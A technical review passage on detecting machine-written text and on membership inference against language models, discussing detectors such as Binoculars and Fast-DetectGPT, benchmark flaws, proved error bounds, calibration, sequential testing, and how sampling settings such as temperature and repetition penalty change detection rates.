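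The methods' rankings on detection and membership inference had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 over all 15 methods and 0.78 over the ten that did best on membership. Binoculars, a detector, came first on both tasks. It also came first by a wide margin when substitute models scored text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. In that comparison, two membership tests, Min-K% and DC-PDD, matched or beat some strong detectors. DC-PDD compares the model's predictions with how common each token is in a general corpus.

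The correlation concerns the order of the methods, and their success rates differed greatly between the tasks. On Wikipedia text, plain loss had an AUROC of 0.512 to 0.565 for membership, depending on the size of the model, but 0.914 to 1.000 for detection. Averaged over the five kinds of prose with Pythia-12B, the largest model, loss reached 0.551 on membership, Min-K%++ 0.574 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.582. The membership ranking therefore depends on differences of a few hundredths among methods that all do little better than chance. (Computer code was easier, with an AUROC of 0.836 for loss with Pythia-12B, but Koike and colleagues left it out of the ranking so that both tasks would use ordinary prose.)

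The zlib ratio was the clearest exception to the pattern, ranking 10th on membership and 14th on detection. Members and non-members are both human writing and compress about equally well, so dividing by compressed size doesn't hurt membership inference. Machine text is more predictable and more compressible than human text, so the loss and the compressed size both fall and their ratio hardly changes.

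The reference-model ratio was also erratic for detection. When the reference was a smaller model from the source model's family, the AUROC ranged from 0.126 on Llama's recipes to 0.978 on news articles by MPT-30B-Chat. This is likely because a model's text is predictable to smaller models in its family, so subtracting their log-likelihood can remove much of the signal.

### Machine text mistaken for training data

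Earlier in 2025, Naseh and Mireshghallah had shown in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* how the overlap affects membership tests. They tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, which was trained on the Pile, first comparing Wikipedia passages from its training data (members) with human-written passages from outside it (non-members). They then replaced the non-members with machine text. Several models each received the first 30 tokens of a human non-member and continued it for up to 200 tokens.

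A working test should still rank real training data above these continuations, which the model had never seen. The table gives AUROCs on the Wikipedia passages. A value below 0.5 means that the test usually ranked the continuations higher.

| Author of the non-members | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference ratio | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
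| GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Pythia | 0.309 | 0.163 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.799 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.269 | 0.559 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

The AUROC for loss fell from 0.66 to 0.20 when the non-members were Llama 3.1 text, so a Llama continuation had about an 80% chance of looking more like training data than a passage GPT-Neo had trained on. Min-K%++, a more refined test, did even worse. The effect was weaker on scientific papers, where the AUROC for loss stayed above 0.6 with text from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

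The table doesn't quite support Naseh and Mireshghallah's claim that zlib alone withstands machine text. If zlib responded only to membership, its AUROC would stay near the 0.623 it reached with human non-members. It rose to 0.958 with Llama 2 text, so the score also responded to machine authorship, but in the opposite direction. This fits Koike and colleagues' explanation that machine text has a smaller compressed size, and dividing by it raises the zlib score. Human writing can therefore look like training data under zlib merely because a person wrote it.

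The reference ratio was more robust than Naseh and Mireshghallah's summary suggests. With text from either Llama model or GPT-3.5, its AUROC stayed between 0.559 and 0.613, close to its value with human non-members. Comparing two models seems to have cancelled whatever makes machine text predictable to models in general. The ratio failed on GPT-Neo's own text, where the AUROC was 0.061. On scientific papers, the AUROC rose to about 0.9 with text from the same three outside models, so there the ratio too was partly separating human from machine writing.

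### Learning from many context lengths

All of these scores condition each token on the whole text before it. Sun and Cai propose likelihood-array regression (LAR), which also uses shorter contexts. The model scores each token given only the previous token, then the previous two, and so on back to the start of the text. That gives four probabilities for the fifth token and 32,640 for a text of 256 tokens. In the Hemingway example, "rises" is very likely after "The sun also" but presumably much less likely after "also" alone, so the array would show how much of the context the prediction depends on.

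LAR computes five features for each of these probabilities: the log-probability, its increase over the token's log-probability with no context, standardised versions of both, and the rate at which the standardised log-probability changes as the context grows. It places them on a common grid so that texts of different lengths line up. A regularised logistic regression then learns from labelled texts which combinations of context length, position in the text and feature value indicate a member or machine text. This version is LAR-1, and LAR-2 adds features for how the probabilities of the same token at different context lengths vary together.

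The membership test used WikiMIA, a benchmark of 1,650 Wikipedia passages. The detection test used 600 human passages and 600 continuations by GPT-4o. Each column gives the range over five scoring models. The models in the detection column were all substitutes for GPT-4o.

| Method | AUROC, membership | AUROC, detection |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, or average log-likelihood | 0.531–0.647 | 0.644–0.824 |
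| Min-K%++ | 0.614–0.780 | – |
| ReCaLL | 0.765–0.871 | – |
| Fast-DetectGPT | – | 0.664–0.773 |
| LAR-1 | 0.914–0.960 | 0.985–0.996 |
| LAR-2 | 0.953–0.983 | 0.987–0.995 |

ReCaLL measures how a text's log-likelihood changes when known non-members come before it. At a 1% false positive rate, LAR-2 detected 83.3% to 96.3% of the machine texts and 42.6% to 67.4% of the members. Most of the improvement from adding shorter contexts remained when Sun and Cai gave competing regressions the same labels. With Pythia-1B on WikiMIA, for example, LAR-1's AUROC rose from 0.802 with only the full context to 0.908 with all context lengths.

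The membership result is much weaker than it looks because of how WikiMIA assigns its labels. Passages from articles about events count as members if the article dates from before 2017 and as non-members if it dates from after January 1, 2023, so a classifier can succeed just by telling old text from new. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports that a simple classifier trained on the words in the passages, with no access to any language model, found 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate. At the same rate, the best published membership test had found 43.2%, and a method that used only the dates mentioned in each passage found 52.3%.

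At the same false positive rate, LAR-2's true positive rate was between 74.9% and 93.1%, lower than the word classifier's with every scoring model. LAR uses probabilities instead of words, but a model whose training data ended before 2023 is likely to assign low probability to that year's names and events, so the regression could have learned this pattern and nothing about membership.

Das and colleagues found similar flaws in all eight evaluation sets they examined. In one, based on scientific papers, classifying a paper as a member if it cited only work from before 2022 identified 10.6% of members with no false positives. The best membership test identified 5.9% at a 1% false positive rate. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the newer benchmarks it checked. Das and colleagues recommend using models with a clear split between training and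 test data, such as those trained on the Pile. Koike and colleagues measured AUROCs just above 0.5 on such a split, and these are therefore a better guide to ordinary membership tests than the high figures on WikiMIA.

The detection result is sounder, because each human passage and its GPT-4o counterpart shared a genre, an opening and a length. When Sun and Cai left one genre out of the training texts, the AUROC fell by at most 0.021. Results were similar for text from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each time the training and test texts came from the same generator. The experiments therefore don't show how well LAR would detect text from a generator missing from its training examples.

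The need for labelled data limits membership inference more than detection. With 100 labelled texts, LAR-2's median AUROC was 0.955 on detection but 0.714 on WikiMIA. Anyone can produce labelled machine text by prompting a model. For membership inference, an auditor needs texts known to be in the suspected model's training data and comparable texts that were not. Few developers publish enough about their training data to make that possible.

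### What a high score leaves open

Suppose an investigator scores a suspicious text with an open-weight model and finds it unusually probable. The model may have written the text or trained on it, a similar model may have written it, or the wording may just be predictable, as in a contract. More than one of these can be true, since machine-written text from the web ends up in training data. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the investigator needs another kind of evidence.

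Dates are the easiest evidence to use. A model cannot have trained on a text written after its training data was collected, and it cannot have written a text older than the model. Both arguments depend on a reliable date for the text, and the first also fails if someone later fine-tuned the model on newer data.

Scores from other models can help separate the suspected model from similar ones. If several unrelated models assign the text the same probability, there is little reason to link it to one of them. The reference ratio's steady results on Llama and GPT-3.5 text in Naseh and Mireshghallah's Wikipedia experiment support this. However, a gap in the suspected model's favour does not show whether that model wrote the text or was trained on it, because GPT-Neo's own text produced an even larger gap than its training data did.

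*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* refines this comparison for a fine-tuned model and its base model by concentrating on positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Where the top guess is correct, both models usually give the right token a high probability, so comparing them there provides little evidence of membership. Where it is wrong, fine-tuning still raises the probability of the actual token if the text was in the fine-tuning data. But text sampled from the fine-tuned model would also contain many tokens that fine-tuning had made more probable, so a high score could again mean that the model wrote the text.

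Another approach is to test whether the model can reproduce the text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a method that gives the model the opening of a text, samples several continuations and measures how closely they match the rest. The method needs no token probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

A long exact match is better evidence of training than of authorship if the model samples at random, because such a model rarely writes the same passage twice. The toy model would reproduce a typical 50-token passage of its own about once in 4 × 10²² attempts. Real models can be far more predictable, and at a temperature near zero a model gives almost the same answer to the same prompt every time. The investigator therefore has to sample at an ordinary temperature and look for long matches of distinctive wording. Failure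 to reproduce the text is weak evidence that the model did not train on it, since a model can train on a text without memorising it.

The strongest membership tests train many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it. Machine-written text is predictable to both groups, so comparing them isolates the effect of training on that text. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* reports that such attacks, using 128 reference models, can succeed on pretrained language models, depending on the size of the model and of its training set. An outside investigator can rarely use this method. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the more usual situation, in which an auditor has a single deployed model and cannot train others. Traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data may offer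 another method, which the section on attribution covers.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) sets a higher standard and accepts three kinds of evidence as proof of training. The first is a canary, a made-up text that a data owner picks at random from a list of candidates and publishes. If the model ranks the canary first among 1,000 candidates, the chance of this happening without training on it is 1 in 1,000. Because the choice was random, the other 999 are a fair comparison group, which benchmarks with date-based labels lack. The second is a watermark in the training data, and the third is extraction, in which the model reproduces a substantial part of the data. Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the model trains, so extraction is usually the only option for a text that turns up in an incident.

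## Error rates, text length and the limits of any test

Error rates measured on a benchmark apply to texts like those in the benchmark, while a proved error rate covers every text that meets the conditions of the proof. Radvand and colleagues have proved error rates for tests of whether a specified model wrote a text, and other researchers have proved limits that no detector can exceed. How much these results help an investigator depends mostly on the assumptions about human writing used in the proofs.

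### A test with proved error bounds

Radvand and colleagues test whether a named model A wrote a text by subtracting A's average entropy along the text from the text's log-perplexity under A. If A wrote the text, the difference should be close to zero, so the test attributes the text to A when the difference is within a tolerance t of zero. The default assumption is that A did not write the text, so a false positive means wrongly attributing it to A.

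When one model both scores the text and proposes the alternatives, the score is the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's statistic with the sign flipped, divided by the length of the text. The new part is a bound on how far the score can deviate in a text of a given length.

In the toy model, the expected surprise is 1.040 nats at every position. Half the time the model picks its top token, whose surprise is 0.347 below that, and half the time it picks a lower token, whose surprise is 0.347 above it. These deviations add up like fair coin flips, so after N tokens their total is typically about 0.347√N from zero and their average about 0.347/√N, or 0.035 at 100 tokens. In a real model, the size of each deviation depends on the tokens already written, but its expected value is still zero because the test subtracts the surprise expected after exactly those tokens. The running total of such deviations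 is called a martingale, and its average per token shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, even though the tokens depend on one another.

A single token's surprise has no upper limit, which complicates the proof. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats, but A also picks it only once in a million times. Radvand and colleagues show that the logarithm of the vocabulary size K is enough to bound the effect. For any t below c log K, the chance that A's own text falls outside the tolerance is at most

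2 exp( −N t² / (c log K)² ), where c = 4√2 / log 2 ≈ 8.16

A similar bound covers texts by other writers, if their scores are far enough from zero. Both bounds fall exponentially with length, and halving t quadruples the number of tokens needed for the same bound. In general, no test's error rates can fall faster than exponentially. For two sources that pick tokens independently, the two error rates of any test on N tokens add up to at least ½ exp(−N·D), where D is the KL divergence between the sources. D is 0.057 for the even-handed writer and the toy model, so at 20 tokens the two rates add up to at least 16%.

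An exponential bound can fall very slowly at first. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the formula guarantees a miss rate below 1% only for texts of about 165,000 tokens or more, the length of a novel. Radvand and colleagues need far less text with a variant that treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This limits each token's contribution to 6.9 nats, and a correction keeps the expected score of A's own text at zero. If every other writer's expected score is at least one nat per token from zero, 506 tokens are enough to keep both error rates within 1%, and 726 tokens to keep them within 0.1%. At half a nat, the 1% guarantee takes about 2,000 tokens. Radvand and colleagues describe one nat as a common gap between human and machine text, but the gap varies with the writer and the model.

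For the test between two lists of models, the same variant requires 440 tokens to reach 1% error rates when each list has one model and the separation is one nat. With ten models on each list, it requires 660 tokens, because the length grows only with the logarithm of the list size.

### Where the assumptions fail

The bound on wrongly naming A covers only writers whose average surprise under A differs from A's entropy by a fixed minimum. For example, the writer in the discussion of AdaDetectGPT who never used the middle of three tokens had an average surprise equal to the model's entropy. The test would attribute that writer's text to the model, and more text would only make the wrong result look more certain. Ordinary human text of the kind A trained on may have the same problem, since training tends to bring its average surprise to the same level as A's entropy.

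In their detection experiments, Radvand and colleagues used a one-sided test that attributes a text to A whenever its score falls below a threshold, because each text began with 30 human-written tokens that shifted the score. They extend the proof to this version on the condition that the writer's KL divergence from A exceeds A's own entropy. This condition is demanding, and neither invented writer meets it, since their divergences are 0.057 and 0.193 and the toy model's entropy is 1.040. The contract writer's text is less surprising than the model's own, so the one-sided test would attribute it to the model, while the two-sided test with a small tolerance would not.

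The bound on misses holds only under the conditions that make Fast-DetectGPT's score average zero, including plain sampling and a known prompt. If A samples at a lower temperature, the two-sided test may wrongly rule it out as the source of its own text.

The two-list test has a weaker requirement, a minimum KL divergence between models on different lists. KL divergence is positive whenever two models differ, even if their average surprise is the same. But both the test and its proof cover only models on the lists.

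Both tests also need A's probabilities. When an investigator has to estimate them by sampling, the proof for the two-list test still holds with enough samples. For a 500-token text, a vocabulary of 50,000, a separation of one nat and a 1% allowance for bad estimates, the proof requires more than 400 trillion samples per token, so only experiments support using 1,000.

### How the tests did in practice

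For the two-list test, Radvand and colleagues had four models continue the openings of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs to 300 tokens. They put each model in turn alone on one list and the remaining three on the other. The test wrongly attributed text to the lone model at most 2% of the time. It missed 14% of Llama-3-8B's news articles and 10% of its Wikipedia paragraphs, probably because the older Llama-2-7B was among the alternatives. For the other three models, it missed at most 4%.

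The next table shows the share of machine texts that the single-model test caught while flagging at most 1% of human texts. Each model scored its own text. Erebus is a 20-billion-parameter model trained on stories and novels. The last two columns come from a separate run with mostly shorter texts.

| Text | Source model | Score with exact probabilities | Binoculars | Shorter texts, exact | Shorter texts, 1,000 samples per token |
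|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama-3-8B | 97% | 99% | 93% | 89% |
| News | Erebus | 100% | 89% | 83% | 71% |
| News | Qwen-32B | 100% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Wikipedia | Llama-3-8B | 96% | 96% | 87% | 50% |
| Wikipedia | Erebus | 92% | 86% | 48% | 47% |
| Wikipedia | Qwen-32B | 72% | 26% | 52% | 24% |
| Stories | Llama-3-8B | 90% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Stories | Erebus | 99% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
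| Stories | Qwen-32B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling reduces detection only slightly on stories, but on Wikipedia text it roughly halves detection for two of the three models. Ten samples per token were far too few for Wikipedia text, where the test detected 5% of Qwen's texts and none of Erebus's.

These experiments test the score but not the bounds, because the thresholds came from the human texts in each experiment instead of the proof. They do suggest that the bounds overstate how much text detection needs. In most cases, detection came within two percentage points of its 150-token level after 30 to 150 tokens of generated text. News and stories usually needed 20 to 30 tokens, and Wikipedia text needed 50 to 100. The 150-token level can itself be low, however, so reaching it early does not mean that detection is accurate.

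The source models were unavailable in the last experiment, so a small substitute, Falcon-RW-1B, scored the RAID benchmark's texts from 11 other models. At a 5% false positive rate, the score detected 82.5% of unaltered machine texts, compared with 79.6% for Binoculars, 73.6% for Fast-DetectGPT and 85.0% for Originality, a commercial detector. Under the proof, all of these texts count as "not A" because Falcon wrote none of them, so the score works here as an ordinary zero-shot detector without any guarantee. Its detection rate ranged from 54.0% to 99.4%, depending on the type of source model and how that model chose its tokens.

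### A ceiling for every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, set an upper limit on detection that applies to any score. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text belongs to the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

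A detector with a threshold flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. For four-token texts by the toy model and the even-handed writer, TV is 0.28, so AUROC can be at most 0.74. The likelihood ratio, which is the best possible test, reaches only 0.68 because the formula gives only an upper bound. Koike and colleagues state the same limit as an error rate. If human and machine texts are equally common, every test misjudges at least (1 − TV)/2 of them, which is 36% for these four-token texts.

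The theorem holds for any two distributions, but it does not establish how far apart human and machine text are. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that better models move closer to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with two experiments. In one, small neural networks trained on artificial three-token sequences came closer to the true distribution as they grew. In the other, larger GPT-2 models came closer to web text, after the researchers had sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group. This sorting can only hide differences, so the measured distances are lower than the real ones. Both experiments also used models that imitate their training data, whereas developers train chat models further to give helpful answers, and nothing in that process requires the answers to be distributed like human writing.

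### What more text can restore

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* replies that the ceiling on AUROC rises with the amount of text. If an investigator has n independent texts from one source, the relevant distance is between whole collections of n texts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast in n as long as the two underlying distributions differ. In the toy example, the distance between the model and the even-handed writer grows from 0.28 at four tokens to about 0.91 at 100 tokens, which raises the ceiling from 0.74 to above 0.99.

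The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number. For a TV of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.9, the formula gives about 230 texts, up to an unspecified constant factor. A second theorem covers texts that depend on one another, such as sentences on the same topic, and shows that more of them are needed.

The two results are compatible. The first limits how well a detector can do with the text it has, and the second describes how that limit changes as the amount of text grows. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* calls the first conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out length and the number of texts. That criticism applies better to a social media account with hundreds of posts than to a single short message, where no further text may exist.

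The experiments behind the reply support the claim that detection improves with more text, but not the size of the improvement. A simple word-count classifier improved from an AUROC of 0.73 on single texts to 0.97 on pairs from the same source, and OpenAI's trained detectors rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 as texts got longer. The paper also estimates that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences, using 500 human and 500 GPT-2 passages per dataset. Some of that rise is probably an artefact. Almost any six-word sequence occurs only once in so small a collection, so two collections by the same author would also look very different.

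The likelihood-ratio test also requires a probability distribution for human writing, which is unknown. If the substitute doesn't fit the author, such as a model of a generic writer when the author drafts contracts, more text only makes the error more certain.

### Thresholds set on human writing

Conformal prediction uses the scores of a sample of human texts to set a detection threshold, without having to describe the distribution they come from. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machine-text detectors. The investigator scores the human texts and sets the threshold near the top of their scores. With 999 texts and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score from the bottom. A new human text from the same population is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only the top ten lead to a false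 alarm. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 1% for any detector and any distribution of scores. A 1% guarantee requires at least 99 human texts.

Because scores depend strongly on length, Zhu and colleagues sort the human texts into length bands and give each band its own threshold. A single threshold let many short machine texts through. On the MAGE benchmark, with a limit of 0.5% on false positives, separate thresholds raised Binoculars' detection rate for machine texts from 24.1% to 73.3%. On RealDet, their own collection of 15 kinds of writing, the rate rose from 73.6% to 84.3%. Separate thresholds require more human text, since every band needs at least 199 examples to support a 0.5% limit.

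The guarantee depends on the new text coming from the same population as the calibration texts. In the main experiments, both came from the same dataset, and the false positive rates stayed within their limits. Zhu and colleagues then calibrated Binoculars on one source and tested it on others, with a target false positive rate of 1%. Calibrating only on BBC news, scientific abstracts or answers from a Reddit forum gave higher false positive rates than calibrating on mixed collections.

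Suppose an investigator in the toy model calibrates the Fast-DetectGPT score on 100-token texts by even-handed writers. A cut-off that flags about 1% of their texts catches about 86% of the model's, but it also flags practically every text by the contract writer. Calibrating on contracts would avoid these false positives, but it would raise the cut-off so high that the test would almost never catch the model.

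Mixed calibration data reduces the danger without removing it, because the guarantee is an average over the population. If a tenth of the writers in a collection write formulaically, they could account for all the false alarms, and a 1% limit overall would allow a 10% rate for them. Calibration on human text also leaves the miss rate open and cannot name the model. (A different test, described in the section on attribution, gets exact p-values from the order of a model's training data.)

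### Testing a stream of posts

An investigator who watches an account over time has more text, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. A detector that correctly classifies 99% of human posts has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 posts from a human account, and a 99% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 500. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, replace the repeated tests with a single sequential test based on betting.

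The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new post, the program draws a random human text from a reference collection, scores both and bets on the difference. If the account's average score equals the reference average, wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An investigator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the account therefore raises an alarm only when wealth reaches 20.

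Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the account's posts average 0.2 above the human texts. A bettor who stakes half the difference gains 10% in an average round, so the bettor's wealth would reach 20 after 32 posts if every round were average. Real scores fluctuate, which slows the growth. The program adjusts its stake as it goes and caps it to keep wealth from becoming negative, as the theorem requires.

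The test detects differences from the reference collection, and it is guaranteed to find any difference eventually, including one between two human writers. Chen and Wang therefore allow a margin ε and raise an alarm only when the evidence shows a larger gap. The test will still eventually flag a person whose average differs from the reference by more than ε.

In the experiments, the stream consisted of either 500 news articles about the 2024 Olympics or imitations by three Google models, and the reference texts were BBC articles. When ε was set to the true difference between the two human collections, false positive rates stayed within their limits for all ten scores that Chen and Wang tried, and the best scores detected the imitations after about 100 posts. An investigator would not know that difference. When ε and the cap were estimated from small samples, most scores that used GPT-Neo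 as the scoring model needed about 300 posts. Several other combinations exceeded their false positive limits because the estimated cap was too loose and wealth could turn negative. The estimate of ε is also weak because it came from splitting 20 BBC articles into random halves, which measures chance variation within one source rather than the difference between two human sources.

The 5% limit also applies to each account separately, so a platform that monitors 10,000 human accounts could wrongly flag up to 500 of them. How many of its alarms are correct depends on how common machine-run accounts are, which the section on incident investigations discusses.

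## What changes in sampling do to the scores

The proof that a model's own text scores zero on average assumes that the program draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. People who run a model usually change how the program picks tokens, and each change shifts the scores of the resulting text even though the model itself stays the same.

### Four settings

Dividing every logit by the temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 therefore shifts probability toward likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 shifts it toward unlikely ones.

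Top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the group is larger where the next token is hard to predict.

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The usual implementation divides a positive logit by the penalty, so even a penalty slightly above 1 can change the probabilities a lot. Suppose "the" has already appeared and has a logit of 20, while the most likely unused token has a logit of 17. Without a penalty, "the" is about 20 times as probable as the unused token. A penalty of 1.05 reduces that to about 8 times, and a penalty of 1.2 makes the unused token more probable.

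With any of these settings, the text comes from an altered distribution, but the test still measures it against the original one.

### The toy model at three temperatures

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the toy model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and rescales them to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Each top token adds 0.347 to the numerator of the Fast-DetectGPT score, and each other token subtracts 0.347. A 100-token text at this temperature has about 67 top tokens and 33 others, so the numerator is about 11.6. Dividing by σ, which is 3.47 at this length, gives a score of +3.3.

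| Who picks the tokens | Probability of the top token | Expected score at 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, temperature 0.5 | 0.667 | +3.3 |
| Toy model, temperature 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Toy model, temperature 2 | 0.414 | −1.7 |
| Even-handed writer | 0.333 | −3.3 |
| Contract writer | 0.800 | +6.0 |

Each of the two human writers picks tokens as the toy model would at some temperature. For the contract writer, that temperature is exactly 1/3, so no test could distinguish this writer's text from the toy model's at 1/3. For the even-handed writer, it is extremely high. The score separates the toy model's text from the even-handed writer's with an AUROC of about 0.99 when the model samples at temperature 1 and about 0.88 at temperature 2.

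Truncation has a similar effect. If top-k sampling keeps the top token and one of the others, the top token again has a probability of 2/3 and the expected score is again +3.3. The third token now never appears, which would be strong evidence by itself, but a score built on averages does not reflect it.

An investigator who knows the temperature can apply it to the scoring model as well. Zhou and colleagues show that the temperature then affects the Fast-DetectGPT score only through the alternatives, which the model draws at the new setting, and that the model's own text again has an average score of zero. They also prove that human text cannot score higher on average than the model's own as the temperature approaches zero, though the theorem doesn't cover ordinary temperatures. In that limit, the only alternative at each position is the most probable token, and no writer can choose a more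 probable one.

### Where human text sits on this scale

Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimates the temperature that makes a given text most probable under a given model. The estimate is 1 when the average log-probability of the text's tokens equals the average that the model expects, which is also when the Fast-DetectGPT score is zero. The score is positive when the estimate is below 1 and negative when it is above 1.

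With Qwen3 14B as the model, most of the human collections came out close to 1. Jokes, GSM8K maths problems and AG News came out at 1.1, and Python code at 0.9. Much human text therefore scores about the same as a model's plain samples. Text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 should stand out as machine-written, and text sampled above 1 should look less machine-like than human writing.

This happens more abruptly when there is a long tail of unlikely tokens, which the toy model lacks. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally. The chance of drawing from the tail is about 0.001% at temperature 0.7, 1% at 1, 4.2% at 1.1 and 29% at 1.3. Each odd token also becomes part of the context for later tokens, so the model soon has to continue a text that makes little sense.

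### Thirty-seven settings for one model

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida tested these effects in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They took 2,000 English human texts from 11 genres of the RAID benchmark, with the prompts that go with them, and had Llama-3.2-3B write 37 counterparts to each. One counterpart used plain sampling. The other 36 used six values each of temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, top-p and two further truncation rules. Locally typical sampling keeps tokens whose surprise is close to the expected surprise, and η-sampling drops tokens below a probability floor that depends on the entropy. (The paper's printed formula for the repetition penalty would make repeated tokens more likely, contrary to its own description of the setting.)

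Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both computed their scores with Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version. The source model was therefore one of the two models in each detector, an advantage that an investigator would not have when the source is unknown. The table gives AUROCs for some of the settings. Human text had an average perplexity of 14.3.

| Setting | Average perplexity | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
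|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 547 | 0.016 | 0.477 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 16.0 | 0.954 | 0.866 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
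| η-sampling, η = 0.0001 | 17.4 | 0.767 | 0.780 |

When the sampling temperature rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the AUROC of Binoculars falls from nearly 1 to 0.02. The scores still separate human from machine text, but machine text now scores as the more surprising of the two. Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold at the high-surprise end of the scale would catch these machine texts. It would also flag people whose writing is unusually hard to predict, using up part of the allowed false positive rate.

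Fast-DetectGPT's 0.444 at a repetition penalty of 1.05 is closer to 1 but less useful to an investigator, because the score distributions for human and machine text almost completely overlap and no threshold in either direction would separate them. Even this small penalty disables the detector, which agrees with the RAID benchmark, where repetition penalties lowered accuracy by up to 38 points.

Trained classifiers had a different weakness, which was that they did poorly on text unlike their training data. A RoBERTa model trained on text from temperatures below 1 was right on only 63% of texts when the machine text came from temperatures above 1. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to 95% or more on every group of settings. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the BBC news articles among the human test texts with news from another collection, average accuracy fell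 to 72%, because the classifier had overfit to the human texts it was trained on.

### Why the scores fail, and a repair that did not work

To find the cause, Dubois and colleagues correlated each detector's AUROC across the settings with several properties of the text and the models. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Property, averaged over tokens | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
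| Entropy of the main model's predictions along the text | −0.91 | −0.94 |
| KL divergence between the detector's two models | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| Perplexity of the text | −0.46 | −0.61 |
| Total variation distance between the original and altered distributions | −0.06 | +0.05 |

Whether detection fails depends more on the direction in which a sampling setting changes the distribution than on the size of the change. In the last row, extreme truncation changes the distribution a great deal, but the resulting text is very easy to detect.

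The paper concludes that perplexity predicts detector failure less well than entropy, but this depends on the kind of correlation used. Average perplexity runs from 2.6 to more than 14,000 across the settings, a range that Pearson correlation handles badly. The rank correlations in the paper's appendix are −0.94 for perplexity with both detectors, almost as strong as the −0.98 and −0.97 for entropy. A few outlier texts also distort the perplexity averages, so the average is higher at k = 50 than at k = 75, although k = 50 is the stricter setting.

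Dubois and colleagues attribute the failures to the detectors treating disagreement between their two models as a sign of human writing. This doesn't fit the Binoculars formula well, because disagreement raises the expected surprise in the denominator, which should lower the score and make the text look more like a machine's. More likely, disagreement and entropy both rise because the program keeps choosing tokens that neither model expected, which makes the text unusual.

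The attempted repair replaced the main model's predictions with an even mixture of all 37 altered distributions, to cover every kind of sampling. Performance improved slightly at most settings. At temperature 0.9, Binoculars rose from 0.945 to 0.957. At temperature 1.1, it rose only from 0.020 to 0.034, and Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.369 to 0.353. One probable reason for the small effect is that the second model, whose predictions are used to calculate the expected surprise, did not change. The mixture also remained fairly close to ordinary sampling, because only nine of the 37 distributions push towards unlikely tokens.

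### How much of the collapse matters

Much of the high-temperature text is nonsense. For example, when prompted at a temperature of 1.2 for the abstract of a paper on image segmentation, the model began in recognisable English and then produced fragments of code, brackets and unrelated words. Readers can recognise such text without a statistical test, and few people would publish it, so the near-zero AUROCs at high temperatures matter little in practice.

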